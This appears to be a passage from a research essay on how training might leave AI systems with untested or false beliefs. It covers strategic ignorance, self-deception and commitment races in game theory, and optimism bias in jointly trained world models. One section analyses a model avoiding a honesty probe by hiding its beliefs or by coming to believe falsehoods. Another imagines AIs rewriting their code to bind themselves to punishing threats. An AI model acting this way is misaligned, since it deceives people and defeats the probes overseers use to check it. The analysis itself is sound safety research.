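The optimistic models are weak evidence that training leaves beliefs untested. At high risk, almost every round contradicted their supposed belief, and they persisted because the prompt told them to. They may have been following instructions or playing a role. If the researchers had trained the models on their scores, the gradient would have pushed strongly against a choice that earned −100 instead of 10. The pessimistic models fit the view better. When the risk was zero, they gave up 90 points in each round and almost never saw anything that contradicted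 the prompt. But the researchers had written that belief into the prompt too, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training would produce one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This would mean giving up some accuracy on purpose, since a system that can't believe a risk is low will be wrong whenever the risk is low. These false beliefs would also have to survive in a capable system, and the flat-earth argument gives reason to doubt that they would.

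### Philosophical and moral questions

When a software patch fails after a month, the failure is evidence that the patch was faulty, but for many philosophical questions, no later event will reveal the answer, and experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. A capable system could be wrong about which beings can suffer, or about how much future people matter, without ever making a prediction that failed.

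Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares the difficulty of training AI to do philosophy to the trouble early image generators had with hands. Those generators produced beautiful landscapes, but also people with six fingers. Hands can take many positions, and good images of them made up a small part of the training data. But anyone can spot a bad hand, and developers can always take more photographs. Dai later added that generated hands had become much better. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, but developers can't easily produce more of it or tell whether a model is improving.

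Expert grading may make the problem worse, though it is an obvious remedy. Suppose a developer asks a model for moral arguments and has professional philosophers grade them. The philosophers can reward only the arguments that convince them, so training will reinforce arguments with mistakes they missed as strongly as correct ones. A superintelligence trained this way could sincerely want to help people and still persuade them to adopt a badly mistaken ethics that it might itself believe. Developers could penalize arguments that convinced the graders and were later proven wrong, but this works directly only where someone can prove the mistake.

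A commenter on Dai's post replied that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ AI mathematicians that were bad at math. But people can recognize bad mathematics because they can check proofs. The same commenter argued that the problem isn't special to philosophy, since AI might also produce economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. A mistake about values could be harder to undo if people used AI to make their current values permanent.

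The human judgments that models learn from may come from a process that didn't test them for truth. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge moral beliefs on the grounds that natural selection favored those that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what these arguments mean for aligning AI with values. If the arguments are sound, graders all over the world could share the same errors, and hiring more graders wouldn't correct them.

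All of this assumes that moral questions have answers. If they don't, an AI system can't have false moral beliefs for training to correct. Moral questions might also have answers that depend on people's attitudes, such as what people would value after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that this would make the answers easier for AI to find, because researchers can study what people would care about in other circumstances. But no experiment can settle whether morality depends on attitudes.

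### How much predictive training covers

The simplest reply to the missing-gradient argument is that task reward is only one part of training. Models also learn to predict text on almost every subject people write about, including bug reports, accounts of system failures and engineers' complaints about changes made weeks earlier. A model that knows how often changes to shared settings cause trouble will predict this text better. Next-token prediction may therefore have done plenty to correct the coding agent's belief about later damage before task reward began.

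This greatly reduces the number of untested beliefs, but it works best for facts that people have learned and written about. Most text about failed patches concerns patches people wrote. If the agent's own patches fail in different ways, it can't learn from that text how often they do. The knowledge also has to affect what the agent does. In the earlier example, both patches earn the same reward, so task reward gives the agent no incentive to use what it learned about shared settings when choosing between them.

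On disputed questions, predictive training rewards knowing what people write, just as it rewards predicting "fixed" after a faulty patch if that is what someone wrote. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning which kinds of philosophers answer "yes" to a question and which objections they usually raise. This knowledge may help the model reason about the question, but the loss doesn't depend on which side is right.

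### Whether good reasoning carries over

The other main reply is that general reasoning, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to expose a belief in a flat Earth, will also work on questions nobody tested. For example, a coding agent that understands security certificates can work out that a program with a 30-day certificate will fail next month unless something renews the certificate. Such reasoning helps less with facts that depend on details the agent has never seen, such as how customers will use a new feature.

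Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to philosophy. People know many things that they can't check directly, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. A correct view about this never helped anyone survive or reproduce, but people evolved a general ability to reason, and philosophical knowledge was a by-product. AI could gain philosophical knowledge from training in the same way, and would also pick up many human intuitions from text. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if AI didn't find them, it would probably come closer than people do.

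The comparison is encouraging, but philosophers still disagree about many important questions after centuries of using that general ability. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent. Someone who starts by assuming that only their own nation matters can remove every contradiction from their views and still be wrong.

He thinks the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. They would rely on the systems' record of success instead of graders' judgment. But that record couldn't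 help them choose between two methods that do equally well on the checkable questions and disagree about the rest. The best method for physics might also be a poor guide to ethics, where the right starting intuitions could matter more.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting answers that different systems agree on. Agreement would be good evidence if the systems had reached it independently, but systems that learned from the same text and the same kinds of raters could easily agree on an error.

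To measure how well reasoning carries over to facts that emerge later, researchers could record which patches cause damage within a month, keep those results out of training, and check whether models that get better at passing immediate tests also get better at predicting the damage. Improvement on both would be good evidence that capability improves beliefs beyond the ones that training scores. Philosophy has no such record, so trust in a system's philosophical answers would have to rest partly on how well its reasoning did in other fields.

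## The case that ignorance and false belief can pay among other agents

Some beliefs stay wrong because no reward depends on them. When an agent deals with other agents, reward can also favor ignorance or false beliefs, because the others respond to what the agent knows and believes. Good's theorem, that a lone agent never expects to lose by taking free information, doesn't cover this case.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gave examples of threats that fail when the target doesn't receive them. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom without a way to reach the victim's family, and a racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. Schelling suggested, while admitting that it might be impractical, that a law could make kidnapping unprofitable by confining the victim's friends and relatives so that they never learned of the ransom demand.

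Ignorance protects against a threat only if it comes before the threat and the person who might make the threat knows about it. Once a kidnapper has committed himself to carrying out a threat, it doesn't help that nobody heard it. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance or disbelief might work better than pretense because it is more convincing, though both sides lose if it fails to discourage the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, he recalls the Western diplomats who warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, that his obstinacy could ruin his country. They apparently couldn't tell whether he understood them, and a threat can't influence someone who doesn't understand it. A payments agent that discards every message from unknown senders would be similarly protected from extortion if the extortionists knew it did this.

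### How a false belief can raise profits

A false belief can benefit an agent for the same reason. The following example uses a model from *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 1999). Two firms, A and B, choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and both sell at a price of 120 minus their total output, where 120 represents demand. A firm that expects its rival to produce y does best by producing half of 120 − y, so two firms with accurate beliefs produce 40 units each. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 1,600.

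Now suppose A believes that demand is 150. B knows that it is 120, and can see what A believes. A will produce more than an accurate firm would, whatever B does. Matching A's output would push the price down further, so B cuts back. They settle at 60 units for A and 30 for B. The price falls to 30, but A sells enough to earn 1,800, while B earns 900.

If B can't see A's belief, B expects an ordinary rival and produces 40 units. A produces 55, the price falls to 25, and A earns only 1,375. So the false belief by itself lowers A's profit, and it helps A only when B sees it and produces less in response.

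| Demand according to A | Demand according to B | Can B see A's belief? | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | Yes | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| 150 | 120 | Yes | 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| 150 | 120 | No | 55 and 40 | 25 | 1,375 and 1,000 |
| 144 | 144 | Yes | 48 and 48 | 24 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

If A overestimates demand by t and B is accurate, A earns

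1,600 + (40/3)t − (2/9)t² when B can see the error, and 1,600 − t²/4 when B can't.

An overestimate of 3 gains A 38 if B sees it and costs A about 2 if B doesn't. If B sees it, A's gain is largest at an overestimate of t = 30 and falls to zero at t = 60, above which A loses money.

### Why small distortions usually help

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this result extends beyond one market. They consider distortions of many kinds, meaning anything that makes an agent pursue something other than its true payoff, such as overconfidence, altruism or spite. In almost every game with smooth payoffs and finely adjustable actions, some amount of almost any such distortion benefits its holder. If agents with higher payoffs spread at the expense of the rest, the population therefore won't converge to agents that maximize their true payoffs.

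Let π be an agent's true payoff, x its own action and y its rival's action. A small distortion t changes the payoff at the rate

(∂π/∂x) · (dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y) · (dy/dt).

An undistorted agent has already chosen the best x, so ∂π/∂x is zero and a slight change in its own action barely lowers its payoff. The second term, the effect of the rival's response, is zero only by coincidence. A slight distortion therefore raises the payoff in one direction and lowers it in the other. In the market above, a firm that visibly underestimated demand would earn less, because its rival would expand.

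Heifetz and Spiegel find that overestimating the return on one's own effort helps when effort harms rivals and makes them retreat, as in this market, or when it benefits them and encourages them to do more. If effort harms rivals and provokes them to respond in kind, as in an advertising war, some pessimism about its value helps instead.

If both firms can become biased, each does best against the other by believing that demand is 144, and each earns 1,152. Both would earn more if both knew the truth, but a firm that became accurate alone would earn only 1,024. Selection by individual profit therefore leaves the whole population overestimating demand by a fifth. Selecting pairs of firms by their joint profit wouldn't favor accuracy either, because two firms that both believed demand was 90 would produce 30 units each and earn 1,800 each, as a cartel would.

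### What rivals have to see

The distortion shrinks as beliefs become harder to see. If the firms recognize each other's beliefs in only half of their encounters, Heifetz and Spiegel's formula gives a surviving belief of about 133 instead of 144. If they never do, selection leads back to 120. The result is also about 133 if the firms always see each other's beliefs but face no rival in half of their decisions.

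The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that in large competitive markets, traders who predict badly lose out to those who predict well. Heifetz and Spiegel explain the difference by the traders' anonymity, which means that one small trader's optimism doesn't change what anyone else does.

Rivals might see an AI system's beliefs more easily than a person's. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another, for example because it has the other's source code. A company that negotiates through a model with public weights lets its rivals simulate that model. But when a coding agent trains alone against a fixed set of software tests, no rival can back down in response to its overconfidence, so the distortion theorem gives no reason to expect that kind of training to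 produce false beliefs.

### Why evidence might not correct the belief

Firm A expects a price of 60 when the firms produce 90 units in total, but it gets 30. An agent that learned from this would soon stop believing that demand is 150. Heifetz and Spiegel assume that optimists dismiss a fixed share of their bad results as flukes. If demand were 90 on half of all days and 150 on the rest, a firm would have to ignore eight of every nine bad days to keep believing that the average was 144. Training that scored the firm's price predictions would strongly discourage ignoring bad results.

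*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) shows that a kind of error can survive in agents that, like the overconfident agent in Esponda and Pouzo's example, learn from all their data but never consider the true explanation. The most successful error resembles an illusion of control, in which an agent thinks the outcome depends only on its own actions.

Suppose A believes that the price equals some unknown number minus half of A's own output, and that B's output doesn't affect the price. B always produces half of the demand A leaves, so the price A sees is 60 minus half of A's output. A learns that the unknown number is 60 and predicts the price exactly every time. It concludes that its best output is 60 units and earns 1,800.

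Firm A can also adapt despite its error. If demand falls to 80, A learns the new number, produces 40 units and earns 800, while two accurate firms would earn about 711 each. A firm that was certain demand was 150 would earn only about 244. He and Libgober identify conditions under which an error can displace accurate beliefs only if those who hold it keep learning from data.

This is a difficult case for Yudkowsky's claim that reality hits back at wrong predictions, since A makes no wrong predictions as long as B keeps responding the same way. A fire at B's factory would expose the error, because the price would jump to 60 with A's output unchanged, when A had predicted 30. So how long such a belief lasts depends on how varied the agent's experience is.

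### Agents that don't act on their misperceptions

Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, question the assumption behind the earlier results that agents choose the action that is best given their beliefs. In a simplified story for one of their games, the first player chooses to share or take, and the second chooses to trust or guard. If the first player shares and the second trusts, both get 2 points. If the first takes and the second trusts, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If the second guards, both get 1 when the first takes and 0 when the first shares.

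Whatever the second player does, the first player earns one point more by taking than by sharing. A first player that knows this takes, so the second player guards, and both get 1. If the first player wrongly believes that sharing earns more, and the second player can see that it believes this, the first shares, the second trusts it, and both get 2. So far, this matches the two-firm example.

If a variant appears that has the same false belief but takes anyway, the second player sees the belief, expects the variant to share, and trusts it, so the variant gets 3. As these variants spread, the belief no longer predicts what its holder will do. Second players go back to guarding, and everyone gets 1. Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that selection of this kind leads to agents that behave as if they were rational, given the information they have, even if some of their perceptions remain wrong. In the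 functional sense of belief, those perceptions hardly count as beliefs, because they no longer guide action in the usual way.

Their argument requires that rivals can see a belief but not how its holder will act on it. A rival would be in that position if it could read an AI agent's demand estimate with a probe but couldn't predict how much the agent would produce. Training could then keep an inflated estimate for rivals to see while other parts of the network made sensible decisions. A rival that can run a copy of the agent sees the decision itself, so the false belief isn't needed. An agent that knew demand was 120 and reliably produced 60 units would make its rival cut production just as much.

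Ignorance is harder to undo than error, because an agent can learn to act against a false belief but can't respond to a difference it doesn't perceive. Acemoglu and Yildiz accept that selection may therefore preserve some ignorance when the missing information would have made everyone worse off.

### Refusing to know

*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) gives an example in which a company gains by refusing to read a free report. A government agency needs one of two internet systems, each equally likely, and the report reveals which. A small company decides whether to invest in one of the systems before bidding for the contract. Its large competitor decides whether to bid high or low.

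If the small company has read the report, investing in the right system earns it 3 instead of 2 against a high bid from its competitor, and 1 instead of 0 against a low bid, so it invests either way. The competitor expects this and bids low, and the small company gets 1. If the small company visibly hasn't read the report, investing would mean guessing which system is right. That would earn it 1.5 on average against a high bid and lose it 0.5 against a low one, which is worse than not investing in both cases, so it doesn't invest. The competitor expects this and bids high, and the small company gets 2.

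The competitor must see the refusal, and the small company must be unable to reverse it. Otherwise the small company would secretly read the report and earn 3 against the high bid. The competitor would expect this and bid low. The small company could solve this problem by submitting its bid before the report comes out. Taneva and Wiseman also mention a less attractive case, in which pharmaceutical executives avoid the detailed results of clinical trials so that they can plausibly deny knowing a drug was unsafe.

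The small company has no false beliefs. It gives each system a 50% chance, which is perfectly calibrated. This kind of pressure can leave gaps in a system's knowledge, but it doesn't introduce errors. Someone who wants to learn from the system can deal with a gap more easily than an error, provided the system discloses the gap.

### Forgetting on purpose

People can't choose to forget something or prove that they have forgotten it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that AI agents could do both. A language model can examine a secret in one context window and then discard that context. If it runs in a trusted execution environment (secure hardware that lets outsiders verify what code is running), it can prove that it kept no copy. Attackers have found ways to extract information from such hardware, so the proof isn't perfect.

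One of their examples is a pharmacist who can sell the same customer one pill on each of two days. The pharmacist knows only that the most the customer would pay for a pill is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A pharmacist who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer foresees this and refuses on the first day unless the pill is worth at least 0.6 to them, since buying would raise the next day's price. The pharmacist earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who visibly forgets each sale charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, because the customer can no longer lower the second day's price by refusing on the first.

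Forgetting also weakens reputations. In another of their examples, a gang kills business owners who offer too little protection money, so that later victims will offer more. If all the business owners could visibly forget the past, the gang would gain nothing by killing anyone. A single owner who forgot would still be in danger, because the gang would want to intimidate the others.

An agent that can provably forget what it has seen could also buy secrets more easily. Buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. A seller would risk less by showing a secret to an agent that would forget it if no sale followed. As in the procurement example, the agent loses information but doesn't come to believe anything false.

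### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars can give themselves away by being nervous or contradicting themselves, while people who believe their own falsehoods have nothing to hide. In the two-firm market, B retreats because it knows that A is mistaken, whereas a self-deceiver gains only if the audience doesn't notice the mistake.

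Suppose a sales agent earns 100 whenever a customer accepts its false claim that a device is waterproof. Customers spot a deliberate lie 40% of the time but a sincere error only 10% of the time. Believing the claim therefore raises the agent's average earnings from 60 to 90 per attempted sale. But the belief may also lead the agent to store devices in the rain. The agent comes out ahead only if such mistakes cost it less than 30 per attempted sale.

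For an AI system, this trade-off depends on how well others can detect its lies. A model that can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones gains little by believing the false ones. It would gain more if developers penalized it whenever a probe showed that its statements contradicted its beliefs. It could then avoid the penalty by becoming honest, by hiding its beliefs from the probe, or by coming to believe the falsehood. Trivers's theory gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously but no estimate of how likely it is.

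Evidence about people doesn't settle whether false beliefs are an advantage among other agents. Heifetz and Spiegel cite interviews in which over 80% of new entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third considered it certain. On average, the entrepreneurs gave businesses like theirs a 59% chance. The gap could exist because confidence impresses investors or scares off competitors, or simply because optimists are more likely to start companies.

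### Commitment races

An agent may also stop learning so that it can commit before its rivals do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. They give in to credible threats and make threats they expect to work, so each wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

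Suppose that in a game of chicken, winning is worth 1, losing −1, a crash −10, and 0 if both drivers swerve. Let h be the chance that the other driver has already committed to going straight. Committing now yields 1 − 11h on average. If two uncommitted drivers would both swerve, waiting yields −h, because the agent can still swerve when the other driver has committed. Committing is therefore better when h is below 10%. An agent that puts h at 5% after a moment's thought will commit at once. If h is really 50%, it loses 4.5 on average, compared with 0.5 if it had waited. More thought might have corrected its estimate, but it might also have revealed that the other driver had already committed, which would have forced the agent to swerve.

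Schelling described a similar danger in 1956. Two bargainers send each other binding offers by letter, and each signs before the other's letter arrives. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. For one, bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If they divide 100 units of computing power and one of them can use only 50, the first rule gives each of them 50. The second gives about 67 to the AI that can use everything and 33 to the other. When they meet years later, each may treat a demand the other considers fair as bullying.

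Intelligent agents might foresee this problem and think for longer before committing. Kokotajlo agrees that they have a reason to, but argues that each still gains by committing earlier than would be best for the group. In response to the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people, he argues that an AI could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and that some AIs would have less to fear from retaliation. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

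Some people hope that superintelligent agents will avoid these conflicts by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its original probabilities, even after it learns which situation it is in. Suppose someone flips a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads no longer has a reason to pay, so a good predictor would give it nothing on tails.

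An updateless agent still has to choose when to fix its plan. If it decides early, it can influence others who are still deciding, but it relies on poor estimates. If it learns more first, it decides better, but others can exploit its readiness to adapt to them. In Chicken, two updateless agents with the same mistaken 5% estimate would both commit and crash.

Defenders of updatelessness object that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is a good answer to the claim that strategic agents must stay ignorant, since it separates what an agent knows from what it lets affect its choices. But the trade-off remains, because an agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to ignore has already let all of them affect that decision. If it decides beforehand, it has to do so with less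 knowledge.

### Binding actions instead of beliefs

An agent that knows the truth can also get most of the gains in these examples if it can commit itself to a course of action. If an accurate firm A visibly signed an unbreakable contract to produce 60 units, B would produce 30 and A would earn 1,800, the same as when A believes demand is 150. A pharmacist who could promise to charge 0.5 on both days would earn 0.5 even with a perfect memory. An agent that had visibly bound itself never to pay extortionists could safely read their messages.

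In Schelling's own example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this by showing the seller the bet, so neither of them has to believe anything false.

A commitment also does less damage elsewhere than a false belief. A firm that wrongly believes demand is 150 will use that belief in every decision. In a market without a rival, it would produce 75 units and earn 3,375, while an accurate firm would produce 60 and earn 3,600. It might also build a factory it doesn't need. A contract to produce 60 units in one market affects only that market. An agent that could choose between the false belief and the contract would nearly always choose the contract.

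This reply is strongest for agents that choose their own strategies and have reliable ways to bind themselves, but such ways are scarce. Schelling noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the house buyer's bet. An AI agent might prove what code it is running, but its owner could still replace it with another version the next day.

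Training reinforces whatever has already raised the reward, and an inflated estimate of demand may be easier to learn than an understanding of commitment. An experiment could test this by training agents in the two-firm market against rivals that adapt to them, then using probes to read their estimates of demand. Agents that produced 60 units with an internal estimate near 120 would have learned to commit, while those with an estimate near 150 would have learned a useful falsehood. The test would also need markets without rivals, where an agent guided by an inflated estimate would still overproduce.

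Commitment does not stop the races. An agent that binds its actions early can keep learning and may realize that its demands were unreasonable, but by then it cannot change them.

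## The case that training beliefs and goals together produces wishful thinking

In the two-firm market, a false belief helped the firm that held it because its rival saw the belief and backed down. An agent that works alone can also become too optimistic if a single score shapes both its predictions and its choices. Many AI agents combine a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with a policy, which chooses the actions. Suppose a developer trains both parts of a coding agent to increase the total reward that the world model predicts. Training can raise that prediction by making the policy choose better patches, or by making the world model predict that more patches will work, whether or not they do.

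If nothing tied the predictions to the facts, the model would soon predict success for everything and the agent would be useless. Working designs therefore include some restraint on optimism. But a restraint that only penalizes optimism leaves some of it in place, and in two well-studied cases the amount can be calculated exactly.

### Models that predict only value

A milder problem arises when a world model leaves out whatever doesn't affect reward. MuZero, a program from 2020 that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, plans with a model of this kind. The model predicts the total reward from a future situation onward, and training compares that prediction with a value based on what happened in the game, but the model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

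A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if, for every situation and action,

E_model[V(s′)] = E_real[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state s′. An agent that calculates values with such a model gets the same results as it would with the real environment.

Many false models meet this condition. In the earlier example, shipping a patch gained 10 if it worked and lost 30 if it failed, or −2 on average. A model that always predicts a single outcome worth −2 is value-equivalent. So is a model that predicts crashes when the real failures leak passwords, if both lose 30. The agent would choose well with either model, but a developer who asked it what happens when a patch fails would get a wrong answer. Training on many goals would rule out more of these models, as in the theorems about world models, because crashes and leaks are rarely equally bad for every purpose.

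Training a model on value alone can also distort its probabilities. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that losses like MuZero's favor models with too little randomness. For example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let p be the real chance of success and q the model's. Training draws one outcome from reality and one from the model, and squares the difference in their values. The average loss is the probability that the two outcomes differ, which is p + q − 2pq. If p is 0.7, an accurate model has an average loss of 0.42, but a model that always predicts success has an average loss of only 0.30. If p is 0.3, the loss is lowest for a model that always predicts failure. The error exaggerates the chance of whichever outcome is more likely, so it can make a model too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic.

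The distortion comes from the variance of the model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues remove the distortion by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss, which is then lowest when q equals p. In small, randomly generated environments, this correction gave the most accurate values except where outcomes were nearly certain. In harder tests with simulated bodies, it clearly helped a humanoid trained with a MuZero-style loss but made less difference for a dog. Most programs like MuZero avoid this error because their models predict a single outcome for each action, so the predictions have no variance. However, those models don't represent the odds at all.

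An agent that learns to predict only rewards can perform much worse than one that also learns to predict what it will see. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five kinds of model trained on the same recordings of seven simulated control tasks. One kind predicted only rewards, and the other four also predicted camera images. On a running task with a maximum score of 1,000, the reward-only model scored 217 and three of the others scored about 500. On a walking task, it scored 300 and the best of the others scored 731. It did about as well as the others on two of the remaining tasks. Performance also correlated more strongly with accuracy about images than with accuracy about rewards. One likely reason is that a network can learn much more from an image than from a single number. These results support the view that capable agents need broad knowledge,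 at least when developers give them a way to acquire it.

### A model that weights outcomes by their reward

Designers usually train the world model for accuracy and the policy for reward. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can be accurate on average but make small mistakes in a few critical situations, and that the policy may learn to exploit those mistakes. The paper therefore introduces a single objective for training both.

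Let τ be a trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions, with a positive return R(τ). Let p(τ) be its real probability and q(τ) its probability according to the model. In its tightest form, the objective is the right-hand side of

log Σ p(τ)R(τ) ≥ Σ q(τ) [log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)].

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the real average return, so an agent that scores well on the right must do at least as well in reality. On the right, the first term rises when the model predicts high returns, and the other two together penalize it for departing from the real probabilities. The best compromise is

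q(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′),

which weights each trajectory's real probability by its return.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of returning 10 and a 90% chance of returning 1. Multiplying each probability by its return gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the highest-scoring model gives the large return a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53%. More training wouldn't correct this, because the accurate model scores log 1.26, while the biased model scores log 1.9, the logarithm of the true average return.

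An agent that believed these odds would expect a return of about 5.7 instead of 1.9. In general, the overestimate equals the variance of the return divided by its average, so it grows with risk and disappears when the outcome is certain. The distortion can't make an impossible outcome seem possible, because weighting leaves a probability of zero at zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues observed this optimism in a simulated grid where random disturbances pushed the agent in every direction with equal probability. The learned model predicted that the disturbances would push the agent toward the goal, yet the agent still learned the task faster than one that used a perfect model of the grid. In two robot simulations, the model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's arm before the arm touched it, and overestimated how likely a running robot was to stay upright after tripping.

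The robot simulations contained no randomness, so an ideal version of the method would have had no bias there. The researchers explain that a network with limited capacity can't capture the mechanics exactly, so predictable events look random to it, and the objective can then bias its predictions of those events toward outcomes with higher reward. The problem is therefore broader than the formula suggests, because no system is large enough to model the whole world exactly.

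### Reasoning backward from success

A related form of optimism appears when researchers treat decision-making as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the approach, in which each step counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. The agent assumes that every step is optimal and infers which actions it probably took. Actions that lead to high rewards come out as likely, so the inferred probabilities can serve as a policy.

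But the same assumption also changes what the agent infers about luck. If someone became a millionaire overnight, they may well have bought a lottery ticket, and the ticket must then have won. That doesn't make buying tickets a good plan. In the exact version of this inference, the value of an action is

r + log E[exp(V(s′))]

instead of the usual r + E[V(s′)]. Take an action with no immediate reward that has a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. Its true value is 1, but the formula gives log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9), or about 7.7. Given the assumption of success, the chance of the lucky outcome rises from 10% to 99.96%.

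The formula also underweights disasters. A 10% chance of losing 10, and otherwise no gain or loss, should count as −1, but the formula gives only about −0.1. A coding agent that planned this way would give almost no weight to a one in ten chance that a command would destroy a database. The size of the bias depends on the scale of the rewards. If the lucky state were worth 1 instead of 10, the formula would value the action at 0.16, while the correct value would be 0.10.

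Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can control its own actions and also partly control events. An agent with that power would sensibly use it to prevent unlikely disasters. The formula is correct if each action has only one possible result, because luck then plays no part.

The bias can lead to worse choices even in simple environments. Eysenbach and colleagues tested VMBPO, an earlier method that maximizes a similar exponential quantity, in a world with three states. The state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of the right state half the time. The agent trained with VMBPO went right and received less reward than the agent trained with their own method, which went left.

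### Separating predictions from preferences

One repair keeps the optimistic model and adjusts the reward to compensate. In the example with returns of 10 and 1, the adjustment multiplies each return by p/q, the real probability divided by the model's. The large return becomes 10 × 0.1/0.526 and the small one 1 × 0.9/0.474. Both equal 1.9, the true average. The agent would then rightly choose a certain return of 3 over the gamble. With the original rewards, it would value the gamble at 5.7 and take it.

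This agent chooses well, but the odds in its world model are 53% instead of 10%. Good decisions don't guarantee that each part of an agent is accurate, since an error in one part can cancel an error in another. The true odds can still be recovered from the agent as a whole, because the correction depends on how far the model's odds are from the true ones.

The agent doesn't know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q by training a classifier to tell real events from the model's predictions. If the classifier gives an event a probability C of being real, then C/(1 − C) estimates the ratio. In a grid with obstacles too small for the model to represent, this correction kept the agent away from the walls. Without it, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

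The correction also discourages an agent from exploring places where its model is poor, and it reduced performance on larger robot tasks. The experiments on those tasks therefore used the optimistic model without the correction. This version roughly matched a standard method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, so developers may have good practical reasons to leave some optimism in.

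Levine's repair lets the assumption of success affect the agent's actions but not the probabilities of events. The value formula then becomes the usual r + E[V(s′)], and a 10% chance of 10 is worth 1 again. An agent that learns by acting in the real environment satisfies this condition automatically, because the environment determines the outcomes. An agent that plans with imagined outcomes needs some other way to keep its world model accurate.

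World models are usually trained with a separate predictive loss, which scores them only on how well they predict what happened. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one for language-model agents in two text-based environments, one of household chores and one of elementary science tasks. They trained a policy, a world model and a critic, which estimates the chance of eventual success. At each training step, the policy proposed four actions, the world model predicted their results and the critic rated the predicted results. The agents also tried different actions from the same point in a task, and the real outcomes determined how much weight the critic's ratings received.

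With a similar amount of real experience, this method raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% on the chores and from 39.3% to 52.9% on the science tasks. Gao and colleagues then stopped the world model's learning early in a simpler version of the method. Success fell from 88.4% to 76.3% on the chores and from 47.2% to 38.7% on the science tasks, though they ran the frozen version only once in each environment.

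The frozen model did worse because the improving policy kept reaching unfamiliar situations. Late in training on the science tasks, the ratings were tested on pairs of actions where one succeeded and the other failed. When the predicted difference was large, the ratings picked the better action 88% to 93% of the time with an updated world model, but only 53% to 64% with the frozen one. This supports the view that capability and accuracy go together, but the accuracy came from a loss that scored predictions directly. The test also concerns outdated predictions in general, and doesn't show whether the frozen model had become optimistic.

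### Optimism on purpose

Even a world model trained only for accuracy can end up biased, because the agent's choices determine its data. An agent that wrongly thinks a module is sturdy will edit it and discover its mistake. The agent that thought the payments module was too fragile to edit left it alone, so it never found out it was wrong. Experience therefore corrects optimistic errors more reliably than pessimistic ones, and some unwarranted pessimism tends to remain.

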